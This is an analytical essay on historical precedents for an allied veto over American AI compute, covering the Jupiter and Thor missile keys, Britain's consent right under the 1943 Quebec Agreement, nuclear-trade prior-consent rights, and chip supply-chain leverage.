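The allies first heard of the plan almost seven weeks after the promise. At a NATO meeting in Paris, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told the Italian defence minister, Giulio Andreotti, on 13 December and the Turkish defence minister, İlhami Sancar, the next day that the Jupiters needed replacing. He said the missiles were vulnerable and obsolete and that Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean could do their job better. This was true, but he left out the promise to Khrushchev. In follow-up letters on 5 January 1963, he promised to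 have the submarines in place by 1 April. American officials agreed among themselves to say they would "replace" the missiles and to avoid the word "withdrawal".

When Italy's prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, visited Washington in January and raised the possibility of a trade with the Soviet Union, Kennedy and McNamara both denied there had been one. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome that month and found that "almost everyone" he spoke to suspected a trade, partly because of the April deadline. Italy's president, Antonio Segni, resented waiting three months to learn of a decision he believed the Americans had made during the crisis. Italy's ministers nevertheless approved the withdrawal on 24 January.

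### Turkey's price

Turkey agreed more slowly. Its foreign minister announced in January that Turkey accepted the change, but in February he told the American ambassador that the army would make the final decision. Sancar worried that removing the missiles would leave Turks feeling alone and weaken their confidence in the United States.

Washington offered to deliver the first F-104s early, but only once Turkey had clearly agreed to dismantle the Jupiters. According to the National Security Archive (2023), American diplomats feared that cutting military aid to $120 million, as planned, would lead Turkish officers to stall. The State Department therefore authorised General Robert Wood, who ran the Pentagon's military aid programme, to offer equipment worth up to $150 million without mentioning a dollar figure. He met the Turkish General Staff from 10 to 13 March, and Turkish resistance ended.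 Turkey's agreement to Sweden's NATO membership six decades later also came alongside fighter jets.

The dismantling began on 1 April 1963 in Italy and on 15 April in Turkey. The last Turkish Jupiter came down on 24 April, just under six months after Robert Kennedy's conversation with Dobrynin. İsmet İnönü, prime minister during the crisis, told Turkey's parliament in 1970 that his government had learned of an American deal with the Soviet Union.

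The allies' keys controlled only launches, so they gave the allies no formal right to stop the missiles' removal and became useless once the missiles were gone. Turkey still had some leverage, because Washington did not want to override an ally or draw attention to the secret deal.

Neither Italy nor Turkey got a key to the Polaris missiles that replaced the ones on their soil. Andreotti said that two keys for Polaris would be the "optimum solution", though he realised this was impractical in the short term. Turkish ministers asked for Turkish crews on the submarines, and Washington refused. Instead, Turkish and Italian officers at NATO headquarters would help choose targets, and the submarine Sam Houston called at the Turkish port of Izmir. Italy and Turkey had exchanged a veto over missiles on their own soil for a say in targeting submarine missiles that the United States could launch without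 their consent.

### How an AI veto would differ

Under the dual-key arrangement, an ally's missile carried an American warhead and was based on the ally's territory. But a veto over American compute would mostly cover machines that Americans own and operate in the United States. The table compares the Thor missiles with a veto that uses operating licences.

| | Thor missiles in Britain | American compute under an allied licence |
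|---|---|---|
| Location | The ally's territory | Mostly the leading state's territory |
| Operators | British crews | American companies and agencies |
| What the ally supplies | The sites, the crews and one key | A signature |
| What the United States can use without the ally | Nearly all its nuclear weapons | Any chips the lock does not cover |
| When the ally must approve | Only before a launch | At every renewal |
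| If the ally does nothing | The missile stays where it is | The cluster slows down or stops |

The British key gave Britain a strong veto because British airmen ran the site on British soil, and a single American officer could hardly have launched the missile without them. An allied government with a key to a data centre in Virginia would be more like that American officer, who had to rely on a key in a place that another country's forces controlled.

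The American experience with that key is discouraging. A man leaned on the switch and armed a warhead, British crews made a game of getting around it, and Congress doubted that a key amounted to custody. Even so, Britain had little reason to steal a warhead from the ally that protected it, whereas a captured American government would have strong reason to break an allied lock on compute, and much more time to do so than a missile crew in a crisis.

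The United States addressed weak custody of its warheads abroad by fitting them with electronic locks, and a lock inside an AI chip takes the same approach. But the United States had designed both the locks and the warheads, and it was guarding against allies who had never built a warhead. With compute, the allies would be trying to lock out the country that designed most of the chips.

The closest AI equivalent to a Thor missile would be an American model running in an allied country's data centre. Neither government could use that installation alone, because the host could cut the power and the United States could withhold the key to the model's weights. But the United States could run another copy at home, just as it could launch its other nuclear weapons without asking Britain.

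The missiles are also a poor guide to how allies would behave. Both governments wanted the Thors to stay on the ground, so Britain could hold a veto for years without disrupting anything. A monthly licence would require 48 decisions in four years, and each could lead to a mistake or a quarrel. The lack of any dispute over a British refusal to launch is therefore weak evidence of how often allies would refuse a licence, or how the United States would respond.

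Washington agreed to share control of the missiles because it needed sites within range of the Soviet Union. Submarine-launched and intercontinental missiles removed most of that need, and allies did not get keys to them. American companies can already build frontier clusters in the United States, so allies seeking a veto would need to offer or withhold something other than territory, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

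## Britain's consent over the American atomic bomb, 1943–1948

For more than four years, the United States was committed to not using an atomic bomb on any third country without British consent, no matter who had built the bomb or where it was. Britain gave up this right in January 1948. It was much wider than the right Britain later had over the Thor missiles, the last of which left the country in 1963. It is the closest precedent for an allied veto over compute, because it covered weapons that the leading state owned and held itself.

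### What Britain paid for its veto

British scientists reported in 1941 that an atomic bomb could be ready in as little as two years, and their work helped persuade President Franklin Roosevelt to expand American research. By July 1942, American research was overtaking theirs. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Winston Churchill that its pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should merge its project with the American one while it still had something to offer. Within months, the United States had stopped sharing its results with Britain. Britain could have tried to build a bomb alone, but officials estimated this would take 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and the bomb would probably have come too late for the war in Europe.

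Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it "against third parties without each other's consent". They also promised not to give anyone else information about it without mutual consent. Britain's main concession was the fourth article, which let the American president decide what share, if any, Britain would have in the commercial benefits of atomic energy after the war. The fifth article set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, to run the partnership and settle disputes about the agreement.

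Britain sent many of its best physicists to work on the American project and gave up building its own bomb during the war. In return it got a veto and a good deal of information, though the agreement left the exchange of designs for large plants to be arranged case by case.

The agreement did not specify how either country should ask for consent, how long the promises would last, or how a country could withdraw. Two men signed it, and neither legislature voted on it. UK Parliament's *Quebec*, a treaty list, gives the same date for the agreement's signature and entry into force.

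The promises bound both countries, but Britain, the weaker partner, found them harder to escape. In 1944 the Americans learned that Britain had secretly agreed to share atomic information with France after the war in exchange for the use of French patents. They objected that this violated the third article, and Britain broke its promise to France.

### Sixty-five days to say yes

On 30 April 1945, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the committee, told London that the Americans would soon need to know its views on using the bomb. According to *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009), Anderson asked for Churchill's comments on 2 May, and Churchill took 19 days to send a short reply. Anderson drafted instructions for Wilson that same day, but Churchill kept them for four weeks and returned them with minor changes. When Wilson asked for final confirmation, Churchill simply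 initialled his note on 1 July.

The committee met at the Pentagon three days later. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), Wilson told the members that the British government agreed to the Americans using "the T. A. weapon" (short for Tube Alloys, the British code name for the project) on Japan. He added that Churchill might want to discuss it with President Harry Truman at their coming conference in Germany. The committee took note of the agreement and moved on to the next item.

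The process took 65 days, and for about 50 of them the papers were waiting for Churchill. An ally issuing monthly licences for compute would have had to decide twice in that time.

Britain consented without specifying a city, date or number of bombs. As Hymans points out, its consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further targets the Americans might have chosen in Japan. Britain also gave its consent 12 days before the first atomic test. An ally would be doing much the same if it gave a permanent licence to an AI model before anyone had tested it.

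Very few people in London could have objected, because Churchill refused to brief the full War Cabinet, the service ministers or the Chiefs of Staff. When Anderson asked him to tell more people, he wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister 11 days before Hiroshima, later said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the bomb. In practice, Churchill alone held the veto that the agreement gave Britain. A compute treaty could require a cabinet vote in each allied country, although this would make decisions slower and leaks more likely.

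The three advisers who knew most had doubts. Anderson was deeply concerned about using the bomb. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, on his own initiative raised with Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, the possibility of giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought it was too late for Britain to intervene. He expected the Americans to propose some way of avoiding an arms race before they used the weapon, but they did not.

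### Whether London could have refused

Historians disagree about why Churchill consented so easily. The official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought the British felt too weak to do more than approve what the Americans wanted, and that they hoped to be rewarded with atomic cooperation after the war. Others, including Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, argue that Churchill already valued the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

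Hymans thinks Churchill had not grasped how important the bomb was. On 18 July, after hearing that the test had succeeded, Churchill still urged Truman to soften the surrender terms for Japan. He began to talk about the bomb as a revolution in world politics only on 22 July, after receiving the full report of the test. By then he had already given Britain's consent. His slow replies in May and June fit this explanation well, but he may also have been slow because he thought the answer was obvious.

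Britain could hardly have refused outright. It was also at war with Japan, and refusing would have meant asking an American president to risk an invasion without using his most powerful weapon. The Americans also held all the bombs. A British scientist and a British officer travelled to Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers took off, and flew in an observation plane behind the aircraft that bombed Nagasaki, but they had no means of stopping it. Hymans, who takes British influence more seriously than most, also finds it hard to imagine that Britain could have vetoed a bombing the Americans were determined to carry out.

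Britain might have had more success asking for conditions, especially in 1944, when the Americans had not yet made up their minds. Anderson and his colleagues wanted an early effort to put atomic weapons under international control, knowing that this could restrict the weapons' use in the war. They arranged for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to make the case to Churchill, who treated him rudely, and then to Roosevelt, who seemed sympathetic. But Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea when they met in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. Allies with a veto over compute would likewise have more influence while Washington was still making its plans, and would do better to attach conditions to an early licence than to wait for a crisis.

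Churchill was also unlikely to refuse because he valued the partnership more than the weapon. In May 1944 he wrote of the Americans, "I have no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us." The governments most likely to get a veto over American compute would be those closest to Washington, and their leaders might still trust the United States after a domestic capture had made that trust dangerous.

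### Two readings of the same promise

Roosevelt had been the partnership's main American supporter. A memorandum by his scientific adviser Vannevar Bush, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial note*, records that Roosevelt was "very much in favor of complete interchange with the British" after the war. At Hyde Park, he and Churchill had agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments decided to end it. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and when Wilson mentioned this agreement in June, the Americans could not find their copy, apparently because somebody had misfiled it, thinking Tube Alloys had something to do with naval guns or boiler tubes.

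In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Their officials drafted terms that would have required "prior consultation" instead of consent. Britain was therefore willing to give up its veto about three months after Hiroshima, long before any senator complained about it. But the agreement never took effect, so the veto remained.

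*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later official paper by the State Department's atomic energy adviser, Arneson, explains why the Quebec Agreement was not revised in 1946. American members of the Combined Policy Committee asked whether Article 102 of the United Nations Charter would oblige them to register a revised agreement with the UN. They worried that publicity would disrupt UN negotiations on international control of atomic energy. In April 1946 the British proposed recording the new terms in the committee's minutes instead. The Americans replied that this would still change the Quebec Agreement and would therefore have to be reported.

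Attlee and Truman then argued by telegram about what "full and effective cooperation" meant. Attlee thought Britain, having given up its own project during the war, was entitled to American help with the plants it was now building. Truman said that the phrase covered only basic scientific information and that he had understood it that way when he signed. Attlee urged King to take a strong position on the disputed wording, but U.S. State Department records show that King declined.

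Congress soon made Attlee's position worse. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, often called the McMahon Act, became law that August and stopped the government from sharing restricted atomic data with any foreign country, including Britain. It ended most of the technical cooperation the British had hoped to gain from the partnership, but it did not cancel their veto over the bomb. Congress passed the Act without knowing about the Quebec Agreement.

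### Uranium, Marshall aid and the end of the veto

Congress did not learn of the agreement until 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013), although a Soviet agent had reportedly sent details to Moscow in September 1943. When Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard an oral summary on 12 May 1947, its members were furious that Britain had a veto over an American weapon. Britain lost that veto less than eight months later.

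By this time the United States also wanted British uranium. An interim arrangement in July 1946 divided new ore equally between the two countries. Britain accumulated far more ore than it could use, while the American programme was running short.

In November 1947 Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, met two Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the Joint Committee. According to Defence Secretary James Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the senators described the agreement as requiring the consent of both Britain and Canada, although its text mentions only the two signatories. Lovett explained that the British had feared reprisals if America used the bomb in a European war. He proposed to scrap the veto and remove from the record "any other arrangements which we found embarrassing". He also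 wanted Britain to send most of its 3,250 tons of uranium to Canada, where it could be stockpiled or passed on to the United States.

Vandenberg linked these demands to the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe. He asked whether Washington could make payment for strategic materials conditional on Britain keeping up its loan repayments. According to a note added on 17 November, he also said he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the negotiations failed. Senators can always object to a foreign veto, but in this case Britain also needed their votes for money to recover from the war.

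A modus vivendi, or working arrangement, dated 7 January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement and so ended Britain's veto. The Combined Policy Committee survived, mainly to allocate uranium, and the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to continue sharing information where their laws allowed. Arneson reports that the United States consistently got most of the available ore afterwards, and that British stocks fell to the level of current needs. Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas of research, although the Americans shared less than it wanted.

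The modus vivendi was recorded as an agreed minute of the committee, a form the British had proposed in 1946 and the Americans had rejected. The two sides kept it top secret. By 1948 the UN negotiations had made little progress, so publicity could do them less harm, but the Americans also seem to have worried less about Article 102 when the change suited them.

Canada did not help Britain keep its veto. The Canadian committee member sided with the Americans in April 1946, and in 1947 Lovett reported that the Canadians were willing to press Britain over its uranium. In a draft of his testimony to the Joint Committee, *Mr. Lovett's remarks to JCCAE*, he said they had spoken in favor of the American position in London. An ally with a veto over American compute could not count on other allies to support it in a dispute with Washington.

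### A promise that Truman would not write down

On 30 November 1950, as Chinese troops drove back American-led forces in Korea, Truman told reporters that using the atomic bomb was under active consideration. Attlee flew to Washington for the talks listed in the U.S. State Department's *Meetings of President Truman and Prime Minister Attlee, at Washington, December 4–8*. Truman privately assured him that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain and Canada. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said no, saying that it would not make a man's word any better.

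Truman's advisers were alarmed by the promise and persuaded him to drop it from the agreed written record. Even the private promise had offered only consultation, which lets an ally object to a decision but not block it. Britain, which had held a signed right of consent seven years earlier, was left with a public communiqué saying only that Truman wished to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might change the situation.

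### Why the veto failed

The United States kept its promise at Quebec not to use atomic bombs against other countries without Britain's consent. It asked for consent in 1945 and received it, and it used no more bombs against anyone before Britain gave up the veto. The lack of a physical lock is therefore a poor explanation for the veto's failure. If the bombs used in 1945 had needed a British key, Churchill would have supplied it. A lock would have protected Britain if Truman had ignored a refusal, but Britain needed American aid in 1947 and could have given up a key as easily as the veto clause.

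Secrecy helps explain why the veto did not last. Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 without knowing what Roosevelt had promised Britain, and fear of publicity helped prevent the two governments from agreeing new terms. Congressional approval would have made the promise stronger, but if Roosevelt had asked for it in 1943, there would probably have been no veto. The veto had troubled Secretary of War Stimson from the beginning, and Congress was unlikely to accept a foreign veto over a weapon that American taxpayers were paying for.

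Britain's dependence helps explain why it gave way, although it had some leverage because the Americans badly wanted the uranium it held. In Arneson's account of the 1946 dispute, the British push for information on building atomic plants and do not mention the veto. They may have valued the ability to build their own bomb more than a say over the American one.

The end of the shared war best explains why the Americans would no longer tolerate the veto. In 1945 both governments wanted to defeat Japan, which had no means of bombing London in return. In a war with the Soviet Union, Britain would have more reason to refuse consent, because it was much closer to Soviet bombers than America was. Washington had accepted the veto easily while the two allies expected to agree. A veto over compute would face the same difficulty, since it matters most when an ally is likely to refuse.

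An allied veto over compute could avoid some of these weaknesses if it rested on a public treaty and a lock in the chips.

| Cause of failure | What a public treaty would change | What a lock would change |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Congress would know about the veto before passing laws that affect it | Nothing |
| No vote in Congress | The promise would no longer depend on one president | Locked chips would still need signatures if Congress changed its mind |
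| Dependence on American aid | Little, since Washington could still threaten to cut the aid | Little, since an ally could be pressed to sign or to give up its key |
| End of the shared war | It could state how long the veto lasts and how it ends | It could delay a break, but not restore a common purpose |
| No physical lock | Nothing | The United States could not use locked chips without approval unless it broke the lock |

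A public treaty would also expose the veto to attack from the start. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper didn't learn of Britain's veto until it had existed for almost four years, but their successors could campaign against an allied veto before the first chip was locked, and again at every election.

The British case also provides little evidence about domestic capture, because Truman was a lawful president and the senators who wanted to end the veto had won their elections. But a captured government could do the same and offer each ally aid in return for its key. If every ally agreed, the government would not need to break the lock. The treaty could make this harder by requiring a public vote in an ally's parliament before its government gave up a key. Churchill and Attlee never had to ask Parliament for permission, because most of its members did not know the veto existed.

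## Consent rights in nuclear trade and why suppliers usually hold them

Britain's veto over the American bomb lasted less than five years, but another kind of veto has lasted in civil nuclear trade since the 1970s. A country that sells uranium or reactors usually keeps a prior-consent right, which requires the buyer to get its permission before doing certain things with the goods, even decades after the sale. Australia holds such a right over its uranium in the United States, so an American ally already has a legal say over some of what Americans do with material on their own soil.

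### A condition that travels with the uranium

Most power reactors run on uranium in which a few per cent of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and a country that enriches uranium far enough has bomb material. Reactors also produce plutonium, which remains in the used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it. Suppliers therefore attach their consent rights mainly to enrichment, reprocessing and resale.

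The American terms come from section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers the export of reactors, their critical parts and their fuel. Brookings' *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2022) describes the Act as perhaps unique among federal statutes in laying down strict terms for American agreements with other countries. The text in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* lists nine requirements. Under three of them, the buyer needs American approval to:

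- transfer material or reactors to anyone else
- enrich or reprocess the material, or alter the form of plutonium, highly enriched uranium or used fuel
- store plutonium or highly enriched uranium at a site the United States has not approved

The buyer must also promise not to use any of it for explosives or other military purposes. This ban is absolute, so the buyer cannot ask the supplier to consent to an exception.

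These rights cover more than the goods supplied. If a country puts someone else's uranium into an American reactor, it needs American approval to reprocess the plutonium that comes out. The buyer must also keep safeguards (accounting and inspections to detect military use) on the material for as long as it holds it, even if the agreement ends. If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its agreement with international inspectors, the United States can demand everything back. This is the strongest remedy, but it does not apply to agreements with recognised nuclear-weapon states.

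### Asking every time or once in thirty years

Japan has operated under both forms of consent. In August 1978, it asked the United States to let it send used fuel to Britain for reprocessing, the first request under a new procedure (Kerr and Nikitin 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). The Department of Energy must find that such a plan will not harm American security, publish the finding and wait at least 15 days. For reprocessing, it must also explain its reasons to two congressional committees.

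The United States and Japan kept making such arrangements for ten years. A new agreement in 1988 gave Japan advance consent to send used fuel to Europe for 30 years, and the Department of Energy separately approved the return of the plutonium by sea for the same period.

Under case-by-case consent, the buyer must wait for the supplier to approve each request, as with an operating licence. Advance consent is closer to an off-switch, since the buyer can proceed until the supplier objects. Australia gives advance consent for defined programmes at named plants. John Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office, argued that this did not weaken its controls, because Australia gave advance consent only where it would have approved each request anyway and could withdraw it if the buyer broke the conditions.

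Advance consent is fair on the day the supplier gives it, but circumstances change. *Australia's uranium*, a report by the House Standing Committee on Industry and Resources, cites evidence from the campaign group Friends of the Earth that by the end of 2003 Japan held 5.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at home and another 35.2 tonnes abroad. A supplier that had to approve each shipment would have had many routine chances to ask why Japan needed so much, while one that had consented in advance would have had to start a quarrel with a friendly government. An ally that gave a law-abiding American president several years' consent to run a cluster would face the same difficulty if someone less law-abiding took over before the consent expired.

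South Korea is also an American ally with a large nuclear industry, but it does not have Japan's freedom to reprocess. Friends of the Earth told the Australian committee that the difference caused resentment. South Korea's current agreement took effect in November 2015 and runs until November 2035, then renews automatically every five years. In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, within the existing agreement and American law. This political support falls well short of permission to open a plant. In September 2026, Kerr and Nikitin still listed the 2015 agreement as the one in force.

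India's terms fall in between. India has American consent to reprocess spent fuel, but only in new plants under international safeguards. An arrangement signed in 2010 covers two such plants, and a third would need a new arrangement. Allies could likewise give advance consent for named data centres and require Washington to ask again before adding another.

American law also sets a test that would be hard to meet for compute. Before letting a country use a newer reprocessing plant, officials must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. A diverted data centre may need no conversion. Its operators could stop serving hospitals and load a model for drafting arrest lists the same afternoon, which is a good reason to limit any advance consent for compute to short periods.

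### Australian uranium in American hands

Australia's first agreement covering uranium in the United States took effect in January 1981, and the current one dates from 2010. The Australian Safeguards and Non-proliferation Office's *Appendix B* lists the conditions Australia puts in all its agreements. Customers need Australia's consent to pass the material to a third country, enrich it to 20 per cent or more, or reprocess it. They may not use it in weapons, naval reactors or depleted uranium munitions, and Australia can have it removed if they break the agreement. Canada also tracks its uranium through its customers' plants. According to Carlson in *Corrections Regarding Various Statements Attributed to or Regarding ASNO*, it gives consent by programme, much as Australia does.

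Nobody can trace Australian atoms through a plant that mixes them with others, so Australia tracks quantities. If an enrichment plant takes in 30 tonnes of Australian uranium and 70 tonnes from elsewhere, 30 per cent of the output carries the Australian obligation. Companies can also swap the labels on their uranium. If an American company has 100 tonnes of Australian uranium in France and a German company has 100 tonnes of South African uranium in the United States, they can exchange labels and avoid two shipments across the Atlantic.

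Customers send regular reports, which Australian officials check against reports from other countries and their own estimates of what each reactor should produce. The Australian Safeguards and Non-proliferation Office's *Output 1.3* records 34,273 tonnes of Australian natural uranium at the end of 2020, spread across the United States and six other holders, and concludes that all Australian material was satisfactorily accounted for. Richard Broinowski told the parliamentary committee that such claims were not credible, given the quantities and the number of sites. The committee agreed with the officials but accepted that nobody could absolutely guarantee against diversion.

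Label swaps show how a partial veto over compute could fail. Chips have serial numbers, so they are easier to track than uranium, but one chip can do another's work. If allies had a veto over the use of 30 per cent of a cluster's chips, a captured government could run routine work such as hospital rotas on those chips and use the other 70 per cent as it liked.

Critics of Australia's uranium exports say a nuclear-armed customer can burn Australian uranium in its reactors and save its own for weapons. Australian officials replied that weapons need too little uranium for this to matter. One weapon takes as little as five tonnes of natural uranium, while a large reactor needs around 200 tonnes a year. A government inquiry in 1984 concluded that refusing to supply nuclear-weapon states would be "an empty gesture". Australia's rights over American power stations therefore do not let it limit American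 weapons. A veto over compute would be just as ineffective if a usurper needed only a small share of the country's chips and could find that many without a lock.

### Has a supplier ever refused?

In 2009 critics told another Australian parliamentary inquiry that the country had never used its right to prohibit reprocessing. Carlson replied that they had misunderstood how the right worked. Australia's agreements forbid reprocessing unless Australia consents, and it had consented only for France, Britain and Japan, out of the 39 countries the agreements covered. But Carlson did not name a request that Australia had refused, and most of the other 36 countries may never have wanted to reprocess, so the figures are weak evidence of whether Australia would refuse a determined customer.

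Australia has been firmer before a sale. It signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India in 2014, but commercial exports had to wait until the two governments settled how India would account for the uranium. Clayton Utz's *Australia–India uranium deal* identifies this as the main outstanding issue. The governments announced a settlement on 9 July 2026 (Davenport 2026, *Australia Clears Path to Export Uranium to India*). The wait shows Australia was willing to hold back supply for years, but the final terms are harder to judge because neither government has published the details.

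### Supply counts for more than alliance

Alliances don't produce consent rights in nuclear trade. America's allies hold no more of these rights than other countries do, and American consent requirements are no lighter for allies. Japan and South Korea are both allies, and both need American approval for material the United States supplied. Australia has the same kind of rights in the United States, its ally, and in China, which is not an ally.

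Two governments can also hold consent rights over each other. In May 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025) gave notice of a plan to let Australia send nuclear material to France for reprocessing. Australia needed American permission because the material carried an American obligation, and the United States likewise needs Australian permission for material that carries an Australian obligation.

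The wartime and missile cases mostly fit the pattern of suppliers holding consent rights, since Britain had scientists to offer and the countries that hosted missiles had territory. But Britain lost its veto in 1948 even though it also had uranium. An ally can gain a consent right by supplying something, but it will give up that right in exchange for something it needs more urgently.

Nuclear trade may also make suppliers look more powerful than they are, because the consent rights that survive are the ones customers can tolerate. Broinowski claimed that Australia repeatedly loosened its conditions for fear of losing sales, which Australian officials disputed, and an industry group warned the committee that buyers refused by Australia would go elsewhere. They could do so because Australia has only about 28 per cent of the world's uranium reserves, whereas buyers of the most advanced chipmaking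 machines have no other supplier.

### What American AI needs from abroad

American companies design most of the leading AI chips but rely on foreign firms to make them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists lithography systems, optics, wafers, memory and production equipment among the things the American industry needs from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan makes the chips themselves.

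| Supplier | What the United States needs | What would stop if supply ended |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing the finest chip patterns, and their upkeep | New chip factories, then existing ones as machines failed |
| Germany | Precision mirrors and lasers for ASML's machines | Construction of new ASML machines |
| Japan | Silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and factory equipment | Chip factories, once their stocks ran out |
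| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips use | Much of the production of new AI chips |
| Taiwan | Manufacture and packaging of most leading AI chips | Most deliveries of new AI chips |

Much of this supply reaches the United States indirectly. For example, a Dutch machine with German mirrors prints a chip on a Japanese wafer in Taiwan, and the chip ends up in Texas. The Dutch government would have a say over that chip only if its consent right extended to everything made with the machine.

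Under nuclear law, a supplier's rights can extend to material produced with its equipment, such as plutonium from an American-supplied reactor. The Australian Safeguards and Non-proliferation Office notes that a supplier's obligations can attach to equipment and technology as well as nuclear material. Similarly, US foreign direct product rules cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology. The Netherlands could in principle use its export licences to require every frontier AI chip made on a Dutch machine to carry the allies' lock.

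Demanding a veto over American data centres would be bold. ASML's machines depend partly on American technology, so Washington could respond with its own export rules. Brookings expects that even a cautious attempt by these countries to build independent AI capacity could bring American threats over chips, cloud contracts, tariffs and security ties. It also argues that they should not use their place in the supply chain to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. A demand for a veto would be much more provocative than anything Brookings considers.

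A supplier that made the demand alone would also face all the retaliation. The five suppliers could share it by making the demand together, but they would first have to agree on terms, and each would be tempted to settle separately in exchange for a better deal on trade or defence.

### The controls that exist point the other way

In June 2026 an American export-control directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The order applied equally to users in Tokyo and Beijing, and it unintentionally cut off Americans too. A veto meant to stop only some users could have the same effect.

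Allies remain dependent on the United States even when they build their own clusters. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings points out that Noetra's computing will therefore remain exposed to American jurisdiction. The United States already has something close to a consent right over Japanese compute because it supplies the chips, just as suppliers usually hold the consent rights in nuclear trade.

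Pax Silica brings many of the suppliers together, but on American terms. Japan and South Korea joined early, and the European Union followed in late June 2026 after France dropped its opposition. The draft letter that Reuters reported warns partners off China's rival coalition without naming China. It rules out "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", wording that Brookings notes is broad enough to cover allied projects unrelated to China. A pact to put an allied lock on American chips could easily be described as such an initiative.

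Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter, so the letter is evidence of American thinking, not of a settled rule. Even so, the forum where the suppliers might have coordinated a demand belongs to the government that would receive that demand.

### A chip does not need refuelling

A reactor's owner has to keep buying fuel, so a uranium supplier can enforce the terms of past sales by threatening to stop deliveries. An AI chip needs only electricity, cooling and ordinary repairs to keep running, so the countries that helped make it have little left to withhold once it reaches Texas.

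The United States also has a large stock of chips already. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the country hosted around 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and cites an estimate that companies replace chips and servers every three to six years.

Suppose American companies scrap every chip after five years, and the computing power they buy has doubled each year. If they bought 16 units last year, they bought 8, 4, 2 and 1 in the four years before, for a total of 31. If all foreign deliveries then stop, the country loses one unit in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. After three years it still has 24 units, or 77 per cent of what it had. Companies mostly scrap chips because newer ones are better, so a government under embargo could keep the old ones running longer than five years.

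An embargo would still severely reduce growth in American compute. On the old trend, the 31 units would have grown to 248 after three years, ten times as many as the embargo would leave. Suppliers therefore have strong leverage over a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, but little over a usurper who needs only the machines he already has.

Suppliers keep some power after a sale if their equipment needs upkeep. ASML's machines need spare parts, software and engineers, so a Dutch refusal to provide them would gradually disable the factories that rely on those machines. But data centres would keep running on the chips those factories had already made. By the time the shortage affected a captured government, that government might have been in power for years.

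An operating licence solves this problem by making the chip need a fresh signature to keep running, much as a reactor needs fresh fuel. The suppliers would have to insist on this lock before delivering the chipmaking machines and materials, as Australia insisted on accounting terms before it began commercial exports to India. If they negotiated after delivery, they could bargain only over chips not yet made.

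## Whether allies refuse Washington under pressure

Even a lock on every new American AI chip would protect nobody if the allies holding the keys signed whatever Washington sent them. The most likely keyholders all rely on the United States for defence, trade or technology, and nobody can know in advance how they would behave if someone seized power there. Their record in more ordinary disputes is mixed. They have usually given way on technology, one in two days and others after most of a year. During the 2026 war with Iran, Britain gave way in part. Spain's government refused to let American forces use Spanish bases for the war, and had not changed its position when it lost an election nine months later.

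### Chip machines for China

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one of its most advanced chipmaking machines to a Chinese company. The Trump administration lobbied against the sale. When the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House in July 2019, officials reportedly gave him a classified report on what China could do with the technology. The licence expired that summer and the Dutch did not renew it.

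In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of American equipment for making advanced chips, and wanted the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar rules. American officials "leaned hard" on both countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance* (2025). Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect nine and a half months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after. The Dutch trade minister had said her country would not simply copy the American measures.

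Both governments had their own reasons to worry about Chinese weapons built with their machines, and Japan is China's neighbour. But both had allowed the sales, which earned their companies a great deal of money, until Washington objected. American pressure probably led them to restrict sales sooner and more tightly than they would have on their own, though they partly agreed with the aim. They might be less willing to agree with a usurper who asked for a licence to run his data centres.

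Even if an ally eventually gave in to Washington, its delay would be useful under an expiring licence. If it held out for nine months before signing a monthly licence, the chips would be off for at least eight of those months.

### Huawei and a tax that lasted two more days

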